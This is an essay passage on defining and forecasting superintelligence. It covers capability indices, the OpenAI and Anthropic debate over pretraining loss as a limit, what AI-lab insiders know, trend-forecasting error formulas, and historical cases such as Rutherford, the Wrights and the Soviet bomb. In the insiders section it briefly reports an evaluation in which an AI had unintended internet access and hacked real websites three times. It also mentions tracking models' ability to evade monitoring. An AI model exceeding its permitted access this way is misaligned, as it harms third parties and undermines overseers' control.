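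The choice of reference computer is a worse problem. An environment that takes a long program on one computer may take a very short one on another, so changing the computer changes the weights. Hutter himself, with Jan Leike, showed in 2015 that this makes the measure entirely subjective. The measure therefore doesn't avoid the arbitrary weighting that Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain of, because its weights depend on an arbitrary choice of computer.

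### The Epoch Capabilities Index

People who track AI progress settle for cruder measures that they can calculate. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which merges the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, partly as a way to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. The core of the model is one equation:

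expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, the number that Epoch AI publishes, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73%, one at 160 should score 88% and one at 170 should score 95%. Each step of ten points adds less to the score because fewer questions remain that the model gets wrong. In practice, Epoch AI works backwards from a large table of scores to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit it best. Two models with no benchmark in common can still get comparable capability numbers if other models' scores link their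 benchmarks.

An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, which scored 2.7 on an earlier scale. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 equal four doublings, or tasks about 16 times as long.

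It is doubtful that equal steps on the index represent equal gains. The step sizes depend on σ, which Epoch AI chose because it is the standard curve, and on the assumption that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores would show which model is better but not by how much. Benchmark designers also target whatever separates current models. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks became better at detecting small differences, the index could keep rising at much the same rate.

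The index is still some evidence that there is something to measure. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and one number can summarise much of this pattern. But the pattern comes from systems that companies build in broadly similar ways, which weakens the evidence. People don't fit well on the same scale because some benchmarks are trivial for them but hard for models, so no single difficulty rating for those benchmarks is right for both. This makes it hard to say what ECI value the best human would have, let alone a superintelligence.

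### Perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that needs no exam questions. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given all earlier tokens)

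Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own codebase. If the logarithms are natural, as they usually are, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. At about 0.76, or 47%, a model began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

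Pachocki argues that perplexity, unlike benchmarks, stays useful as models improve. GPT-4 had largely exhausted the tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but all three models predict text. He wants AI companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He does not say what the first limit should be.

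Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The new rate is about seven times the old one, but that doesn't mean intelligence is growing seven times faster. Because some of any text is unpredictable, perplexity has a floor, though nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects that near this floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in ability.

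Comparing different companies' models is awkward too. A model that splits text into longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. If two models each have a total error of 900 on a document, they predict it equally well, but one that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90 and one that splits it into 900 scores 1.00. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test data and the same method of splitting text, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Suleyman said in an announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that companies might in future have to report error per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokens. They would also need a shared set of test data.

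Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, reports that GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes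 Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Pachocki had admitted that his measure misses advances outside pretraining, and these figures show how much it can miss. But the evidence that o3 is the more capable model comes from the other index. A different mix of benchmarks might narrow the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5, though it is unlikely to eliminate the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

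Kaplan's other objections concern what companies would do under a limit. They could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less able. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan evidently does not expect one number to be enough, since alongside loss he would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

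### Which forecasts anyone could judge

The different versions of the concept lead to forecasts that are easy, hard or impossible to judge.

| What the forecaster means by superintelligence | What would decide the forecast | Could anyone judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best human in each domain on a fixed list | Tests or judges named in advance | Yes |
| A capabilities index above a stated value | One fixed version of the index | Yes, but nobody knows which value to choose |
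| A log-perplexity below a stated value | Fixed test data and a fixed way of cutting up text | Yes, with the same doubt about the value |
| A higher universal intelligence than any human | Two infinite sums | No |
| Better than humans in every possible domain | A test in each domain | A failure could refute it, but no number of successes could confirm it |
| Better in all domains "of interest", with no list | Nothing that both sides have agreed | No |

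The last row is the usual definition, and most public forecasts take that form. A forecaster can say that any domain the AI turns out to be bad at was not of interest, and a sceptic can look for a domain where it fails even if it is good at nearly everything. Both can do this honestly because they never agreed on what would count as superintelligence.

The choice of definition matters even when every option can be tested. Suppose system A in the example above comes out in 2028 and system B in 2031. A forecast of "superintelligence by 2029" is true if superintelligence means a higher average than the best humans, because A averages 80 against their 69.8, but false if it means beating the best human in every domain, because A negotiates poorly.

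A workable test for superintelligence would probably go domain by domain and allow some failures. For example, it could require a system to beat the best human in at least 95 of 100 named domains, by a margin stated for each. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about strange intelligence, even an extremely capable system will have a few odd weaknesses, so a test that allowed no failures might never be passed. The number 95 is arbitrary, but forecasters can use an arbitrary threshold if everyone knows it beforehand. The definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes close to this form, but it still needs a list of tasks and a number in place of "virtually all."

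Forecasts of index values or log-perplexity are easier to score, and company staff can know those figures for a new model long before the public does. But Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. He expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

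## What AI company insiders know that outsiders do not

"You can see the future first in San Francisco," Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, and had then founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He thought that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was about to happen, and he expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), described the essay as a useful synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations.

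If outsiders are to learn anything from such people's forecasts, all four of these premises have to hold:

1. Insiders have private information.
2. The information bears on AI's path over many years, beyond the next product.
3. Insiders judge it well.
4. They report their judgement candidly.

Aschenbrenner made little use of the first premise. He used to work at OpenAI, but he said he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI's public estimates had training compute growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and better algorithms adding about as much again, so "effective compute" grew about tenfold each year. His best guess for the four years to the end of 2027 was slightly higher, about five orders of magnitude in total, or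 roughly the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He thought another step of that size could plausibly produce AI that does an AI researcher's job, and wrote that seeing this "isn't actually that hard". If he was right, the few hundred people owed their foresight to taking public trends seriously, and anybody else could have done the same.

He did rely on insiders when he discussed the shortage of training data. AI companies were running out of internet text, and he conceded that progress could stall. Meta's Llama 3 had already been trained on over 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a huge copy of the web, contained about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. He was optimistic partly because insiders were, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The companies kept the relevant research results to themselves. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected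 that this was only faith that researchers would find a solution, and that companies with secret breakthroughs should publish them for scrutiny. Kannegieter doubted that they had any, because OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had recently said that its internal models were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free.

The month after Kannegieter's article, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, which gave companies a way to improve models without more internet text. The project behind it, known as Q*, had existed since at least November 2023, so some insiders did know something that mattered for the long run. But an outsider reading Aschenbrenner in June 2024 could not tell whether their confidence was well founded or just ordinary optimism.

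### How long each kind of information stays private

Unreleased models are the most familiar kind of private information. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for about ten months, according to Buck and Anders. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, August 2025) pointed to another OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be available to the public for months. Outsiders knew this model existed but couldn't try it. Access is valuable because people who use a model every day learn where it fails, which a headline score doesn't show. They learn mostly about the products of the next few months.

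Results from training experiments can reveal more about the distant future. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how much a model will improve with more compute or data. The best-known example is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind published in 2022. They show how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about these laws before DeepMind published them, and Buck and Anders think the laws would have helped outsiders predict AI progress. Aschenbrenner credits the laws with at least a threefold gain in efficiency, which is about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress at the rate he estimates, half an order of magnitude a year.

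Private measurements of the rate of algorithmic progress would matter even more. Suppose outsiders believe better algorithms add 0.5 orders of magnitude to effective compute each year, while one company has measured 0.8 in its own work. If additional physical compute adds another 0.5 in both cases, outsiders expect a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute to take four years, and the company's staff expect it to take just over three. These numbers are invented. Aschenbrenner complained that leading companies had stopped publishing the real ones.

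Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a rough idea of how long technical secrets last. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capabilities index. In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If developers with less compute and worse data can catch up that quickly, the leading companies probably don't have many large secrets that last for years. But Buck and Anders suspect that open-weight developers train heavily on the outputs of closed models, which lets them copy a model's abilities without learning how its makers produced them.

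Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of his essay, that American companies would by default be years ahead of foreign ones, and that their algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more compute. But he expected this only if they kept the secrets, and he thought their security was terrible. A lag of a few months is consistent with his view if the secrets leaked, and with Buck and Anders's view if there were few secrets to begin with.

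Plans for computing reach furthest ahead, since companies have to arrange chips, buildings and electricity long before they train anything. These plans are hard to keep secret, because suppliers and power companies have to know about them and investors want to. Aschenbrenner wrote that talk in San Francisco had moved within a year from $10 billion clusters of chips to trillion-dollar ones. A company can more easily hide what it will do with the chips. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Before the announcement, an employee who knew about the delay had reason to expect the next big model later than an outsider extending the trend would, although people tend to assume that inside knowledge always points to earlier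 dates.

Figures on staff productivity may be the most relevant, because an intelligence explosion depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies publish some of these figures. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), attributed a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases to Claude. The report described research as significantly faster with AI, but probably not twice as fast. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends.

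The public gets these figures late. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, and the August report covered events only up to 15 July. Its contents were a month old when it was published and will be four to seven months old when the next report replaces it. Employees don't have to wait, but much of their evidence is their own impression of how fast they work, which METR has found to be unreliable.

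Finally, employees know much more than outsiders about safety, including how companies train models to behave, what goes wrong and how managers react when it does. For example, companies have published very little about how they do "character training", which shapes a model's personality and values. Buck and Anders report that some employees have moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI because of what they learned inside, while others say it made little difference.

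This kind of knowledge is little help in predicting what AI will be able to do in ten years, but it can affect when a company builds or releases the next system. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's rules committed it to pausing development at that level.

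Insiders miss some safety problems too. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In a separate case, the company ran an evaluation in which its AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic noticed this only after events at OpenAI prompted it to go back through its own logs.

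### How Buck and Anders reach 2.5 months

Buck's crystal-ball estimate of 2.5 months dates from May 2026. To reach it, he and Anders considered how much more an employee learns than an outsider about safety work, model capabilities, and algorithms and architecture. The figure is Buck's overall impression after thinking through these areas, not a combination of separate estimates for each.

He keeps the number low for several reasons. Competition had pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them, so staff no longer had a model like GPT-4 seven months before the public did. He doubts that companies have much "secret sauce". He also knows of little that people at several companies all know but the public doesn't, so an employee's advantage is mostly knowledge of a single company. The estimate leaves out benefits of the job other than information, such as using the newest models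 in one's own research.

The estimate would probably be different if Buck had been asking about timelines. He ranks safety work first and algorithms last, since most of what people know about misalignment doesn't depend on the details of training. He thinks none of the publicly known architecture changes since GPT-1 matters for understanding alignment. A forecaster would want nearly the opposite ranking, because knowing how a company does character training doesn't help predict when superintelligence will arrive. Knowing the Chinchilla laws early would have helped with that prediction.

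An average is also a poor guide for forecasting because useful secrets arrive unevenly. Someone who joined OpenAI in late 2023 and heard about Q* learned something that should have changed her view of the next several years, while someone who joined in another year might have learned only the name and date of the next product. Buck and Anders could list only three algorithmic secrets that mattered for safety: the Chinchilla laws, reinforcement learning on written reasoning, and the finding that scaling up reinforcement learning for agents would not by itself bring massive gains. They think OpenAI's staff knew the last of these long before outsiders did, and it was a reason to expect *slower* progress than some people were predicting.

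### What employees don't see

OpenAI employees had access to the model behind ChatGPT before anyone else, but ChatGPT's reception still seems to have surprised them. Buck and Anders say the same of outsiders who had already talked to similar chatbots. The employees knew what the model could do, but nothing inside the company could have shown them how the public would respond to it.

DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Employees mostly have private information only about their own company, though they learn some things about other companies through gossip. Companies can also misjudge what their competitors know. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI was careful not to reveal its work on reinforcement learning with written reasoning, but wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew about it.

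Outside evaluators can sometimes get confidential information from several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about the pace of progress. METR's staff could therefore compare the four companies, but readers of the report could not. METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons, allowed the companies to redact or anonymise what they had shared, and let any of them drop out silently before approving the use of its information.

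Companies also keep secrets from their own staff, though they did little of this when Aschenbrenner wrote his essay. He complained that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no internal barriers, and that they talked about them at parties. He guessed that only dozens of people needed to know how to implement a given breakthrough. OpenAI has since tightened its security. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, cites a Financial Times report of biometric access controls around the company's offices.

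Stricter information barriers inside AI companies leave both outsiders and most employees worse informed, and less gossip reaches the outsiders. If only a few dozen people know about a breakthrough, the thousands of colleagues who might talk publicly about timelines know little more about it than a well-connected outsider does. Working at a famous company is then weak evidence that a speaker has inside knowledge.

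### Models that companies keep for themselves

Buck and Anders expected competition to force faster releases, narrowing the gap between what insiders and outsiders know, at least until any company pulled far enough ahead to widen it. But they also thought outsiders might learn less from released products, because a finished application for research or coding reveals less about the model inside it than direct access would.

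The shrinking phase, if there was one, was short. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2", more capable than its best released model, which staff were using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company called it one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. OpenAI, meanwhile, was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Buck and Anders had mainly pictured a company that could wait because it was far ahead. Safety concerns turned out to be another reason to hold models back, and they can apply to several companies at once.

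How far Model 2 was ahead depends on the measure. It led by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He suspects, plausibly, that the index understates the lead because Anthropic didn't need to give an internal research tool a wide range of general skills. The researcher test looks noisy, since Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, but an eight-point gain over Mythos Preview is hard to explain by noise alone. An outsider who followed only the index would have missed most of the improvement in the skill that matters most for speeding up AI research.

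Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its assessments of earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

By late November, Murati's "not that far ahead" no longer described the gap, which appeared much wider. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources gave no measurements, and people who are frightened of a model may well overstate its power. But the public had already seen some of what such models could do, because an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version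 of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

If companies keep their best models for internal use, Buck's figure of 2.5 months will soon be too low, at least for what employees know about capabilities. Outsiders would see theorems, software and scientific results without being able to test the systems that produced them. They could infer that a model was very good at mathematics, but they would not know much about how often it failed or what else it could do.

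Even so, none of these companies seems to be holding back a superintelligence. Mills reports that their internal models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. She also reports that the recent breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic shocked researchers. People at the two companies had seen more of the earlier models and results than almost anyone, yet many of them evidently hadn't expected the breakthroughs.

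## How far into the future private knowledge reaches

Recent breakthroughs may have shocked even the companies' own researchers because discoveries are unpredictable in principle, however much a person knows today. The philosopher Karl Popper argued for something close to this in *The Poverty of Historicism*. His target was "historicism", by which he meant the view that history follows laws that let people work out its future course. The argument has five steps:

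1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history that predicts events as physics does.
5. Historicism therefore has an impossible aim.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. To predict a discovery in full, you would have to describe it, and then you would already have made it. Predicting the wheel in detail, for example, would have meant describing a wheel. Popper thought this was also true of calculating machines and of whole societies of predictors working together, so it would also apply to a company with thousands of researchers.

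The usual reply is that step 2 is true of what people will discover, but not of when they will discover it or how well the resulting technology will perform. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, although each doubling needed inventions that nobody could have described at the start. Farmer and Lafond (2015) show in *How predictable is technological progress?* that people can forecast innovation with errors of a known size.

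Popper accepted that trends exist but insisted that they are not laws, and that a trend that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade. Mises Wire, the Mises Institute's online magazine, mentions a related defence of Marx, whom Popper counted as a historicist. According to this defence, Marx described tendencies and never said they were inevitable. Most AI forecasts are also conditional, for example on nobody deliberately slowing development. How far anyone can trust such a forecast depends on how often trends break, which is an empirical question.

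### Forecasting a trend

Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they picked past years, forecast later costs from the five yearly changes before each one, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead.

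Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. For solar modules, μ is about −0.10, a fall of roughly 10% a year, and K is about 0.15, so one bad year can easily wipe out a year's expected progress. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock carries over into every later year, and there is no fixed trend for costs to return to.

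To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest cost and extends the average change of the past m years. Two things go wrong. New shocks pile up along the way, which adds K²τ to the expected squared error. The estimate of the drift is also slightly off, because it comes from only m observations, and this mistake grows with every year the forecaster extends it. It adds K²τ²/m. Together:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

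In practice K is an estimate too, so Farmer and Lafond multiply the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is about 1.1 when m is 24.

The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. The squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version of the model predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version that includes such runs fitted well. Farmer and Lafond kept records with abrupt changes of trend, so their measured errors already include the effect of those changes. Beyond eleven years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this.

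So forecasters can predict a technology's progress without knowing the inventions behind it, at least for technologies like these. AI may be harder to forecast, because the data mostly measure costs rather than abilities. Farmer and Lafond also left out technologies that had not improved, and forecasters can't know in advance which ones those will be. They also found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest of all, and its shocks, measured by K, were more than five times as large as those for solar modules.

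### What a 2.5-month lead is worth

The same formula gives an insider's gain from seeing everything 2.5 months early, as in Buck's estimate. If time is measured in months and both the insider and the outsider have a 24-month record, m is 24. The insider is 2.5 months further along the same path, so her horizon is 2.5 months shorter.

The standard error is K times the square root of τ + τ²/m. For an event three months away, τ + τ²/m is 3 + 9/24 = 3.375 for the outsider and 0.5 + 0.25/24 ≈ 0.51 for the insider, so her standard error is 61% smaller than his. For an event 24 months away, the values are 24 + 24 = 48 and 21.5 + 19.3 = 40.8, so her standard error is only 8% smaller, or about 10% smaller if her record is also 2.5 months longer than his.

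| Time until the event | Outsider's standard error, in units of K | Insider's standard error, in units of K | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.84 | 0.71 | 61% |
| 6 months | 2.74 | 2.00 | 27% |
| 12 months | 4.24 | 3.64 | 14% |
| 24 months | 6.93 | 6.38 | 8% |
| 5 years | 14.49 | 13.97 | 4% |
| 10 years | 26.83 | 26.32 | 2% |

After the first year, the gap between the two forecasters stays almost constant at a little over half of one month's typical shock. The reduction keeps shrinking because the shocks that neither can foresee keep growing.

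The formula gives the error in predicting how good the technology will be on a given date. Dividing by the pace of progress turns this into a rough error in the date and leaves the percentages unchanged. The calculation assumes that monthly AI progress behaves like yearly costs, which nobody has shown. But the result for distant events doesn't depend much on the details. With runs of good and bad months as strong as those in Farmer and Lafond's data, the 24-month reduction is still 8%.

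An insider knows more than early results, such as how much her company plans to build, but this extra information may improve her forecasts less than one might expect. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study of technology costs, compared forecasts that extend a trend over time with forecasts based on cumulative production, which follow Wright's law, the rule that costs fall as producers gain experience. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so knowing about production evidently didn't protect the forecasters from the shocks that mattered most.

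### When the pace has changed

The table assumes the drift stays constant and that both forecasters estimate it from the same kind of record. An insider who learns that the drift has changed is in a much stronger position.

Suppose a capabilities index has been rising by 14 points a year and a milestone lies 42 points above today's best model. An outsider who extends the trend expects the milestone in three years. An insider knows that new methods have raised the pace to 26.6 points a year, 1.9 times the old rate, so she expects it in about 1.6 years. Knowing the new pace moves her forecast by 17 months, far more than the 2.5 months she gains from seeing results early.

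How long the insider keeps this advantage depends on how noisy the index is. At the new pace, the index rises 1.05 points a month faster than the outsider expects. If K is one point a month, the public scores will be two standard errors above his forecast after about four months, and he will have good reason to suspect a change. If K is two points, reaching that gap will take about three years, long after the milestone has passed.

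Early scores wouldn't help the insider much in detecting a change of pace, because 2.5 extra months of a noisy index can't reveal one. She has to know what is causing the change. Some OpenAI staff had this kind of information about Q* in 2023. If she learns only that a model is five points better than expected, with no change in pace, her forecast for the milestone becomes only about four months earlier.

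The insider's forecast also depends on the faster pace lasting. If it lasts six months and then falls back to 14 points a year, the milestone arrives after about 2.55 years, only about five months before the outsider's date. The insider may have measured the current pace perfectly and still be wrong by almost a year, because she could not have known that the new methods would stop speeding up progress.

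### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Few people knew more about the subject. He had discovered the atomic nucleus, and he ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where James Chadwick had found the neutron the year before. The first nuclear reactor ran nine years after his speech.

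Rutherford's remark was more accurate than its reputation suggests. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, points out that he was discussing experiments in which an accelerator fired protons at atoms. These used far more energy than they released, so he was right that nobody would get power that way. He knew the existing method thoroughly, but atomic power came from a different one.

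Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee in London, thought about the remark and found the other method that autumn. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would multiply by itself. Szilard had no private data. He had read the same physics as everyone else and was looking for a method that would work.

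Leo Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a nuclear chain reaction, or whether any would. The patent he applied for in 1934 mostly describes reactions in beryllium and carbon that involve pairs of neutrons stuck together. The device it describes would not have worked, and a sensible reader at the time could have dismissed the patent.

He did not know about fission, the splitting of a nucleus by a neutron, which the chemist Otto Hahn discovered in uranium in December 1938. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction before then. After news of fission spread, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility independently within about a week.

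Nuclear fission is the sort of discovery Popper had in mind, and no amount of inside access could have revealed it before December 1938. Even Fermi's team, which had been splitting uranium atoms since 1934, didn't know it was doing so. The team believed it was making new, heavier elements, and Fermi received a Nobel Prize partly for those.

The historian John Jenkin has argued, according to Backreaction, that Rutherford privately suspected neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the idea because he feared a new weapon. If so, Rutherford was an insider who foresaw more than he was willing to say, and his "moonshine" remark is weak evidence of what he could foresee.

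### Wilbur Wright in 1901

In the summer of 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a new glider on the sand hills of North Carolina. Its longest flight covered 389 feet and broke the distance record, but the wings produced much less lift than the brothers had calculated. Wilbur later wrote that he had predicted then that men would fly one day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". The brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* explains that the more famous version of the prediction, which mentions a thousand years, is Orville's later recollection.

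Wilbur had some of the world's best private data on gliding. Octave Chanute, an experienced engineer who watched the tests, assured the brothers that nobody had ever done better. Wilbur's data were accurate, yet they led to his mistake, because he knew exactly how badly the glider had performed but not why. The brothers suspected an error in either the lift measurements published by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal or a standard coefficient in the lift formula. A wrong number could be fixed in weeks, but a problem in the nature of wings might take generations to solve.

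They found out quickly. In a letter of 24 October 1901, which Smithsonian Education reproduces, Wilbur told his father that they had been measuring air pressure on curved surfaces in a wind tunnel. He was certain that their new table would be much more accurate than Lilienthal's. An outsider who in August had ignored Wilbur's opinion and extrapolated from the record of longer and longer glides would probably have come closer to the truth.

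Wilbur's pessimistic prediction could also have been self-fulfilling, because it was partly about whether he himself would carry on. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says that the brothers were almost ready to give up aeronautics, and that an invitation from Chanute to address a society of engineers kept them from quitting. Preparing the speech made Wilbur review everything they had done.

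### American estimates of the Soviet bomb

After August 1945 the American government badly wanted to know when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. This should have been much easier than forecasting superintelligence, because the government had only one rival to watch and one device to consider, which it had already built itself. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin found that people with more access to secret information tended to expect the Soviet atomic bomb later, and that less informed people were more accurate. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had the most access.

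| Forecaster | Position | Forecast made | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | Head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Leo Szilard | Physicist on the project | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | Physicists on the project | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Vandenberg | Senator | December 1945 | About the end of 1947 |
| Arthur Compton | Former director of the project's Chicago laboratory | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
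| CIA | Intelligence agency | July 1948 | Mid-1953 |

Groves knew a secret that affected how soon the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb. An Anglo-American trust under his direction had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. The shortage slowed the Soviet project, but uranium turned out to be fairly common in poor ores, which few people had looked for, and Stalin was prepared to mine them whatever resources it took. Groves had based his forecast on what the ruined Soviet economy could manage under normal circumstances. He had also overseen one of the largest industrial efforts of the war, and he probably gave too much weight to industrial production, the part of the work he knew best.

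The CIA's analysts made a similar mistake with better evidence. Many were nuclear physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes reports from a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. The plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union couldn't be making that much uranium, because pre-war geological surveys showed too little ore.

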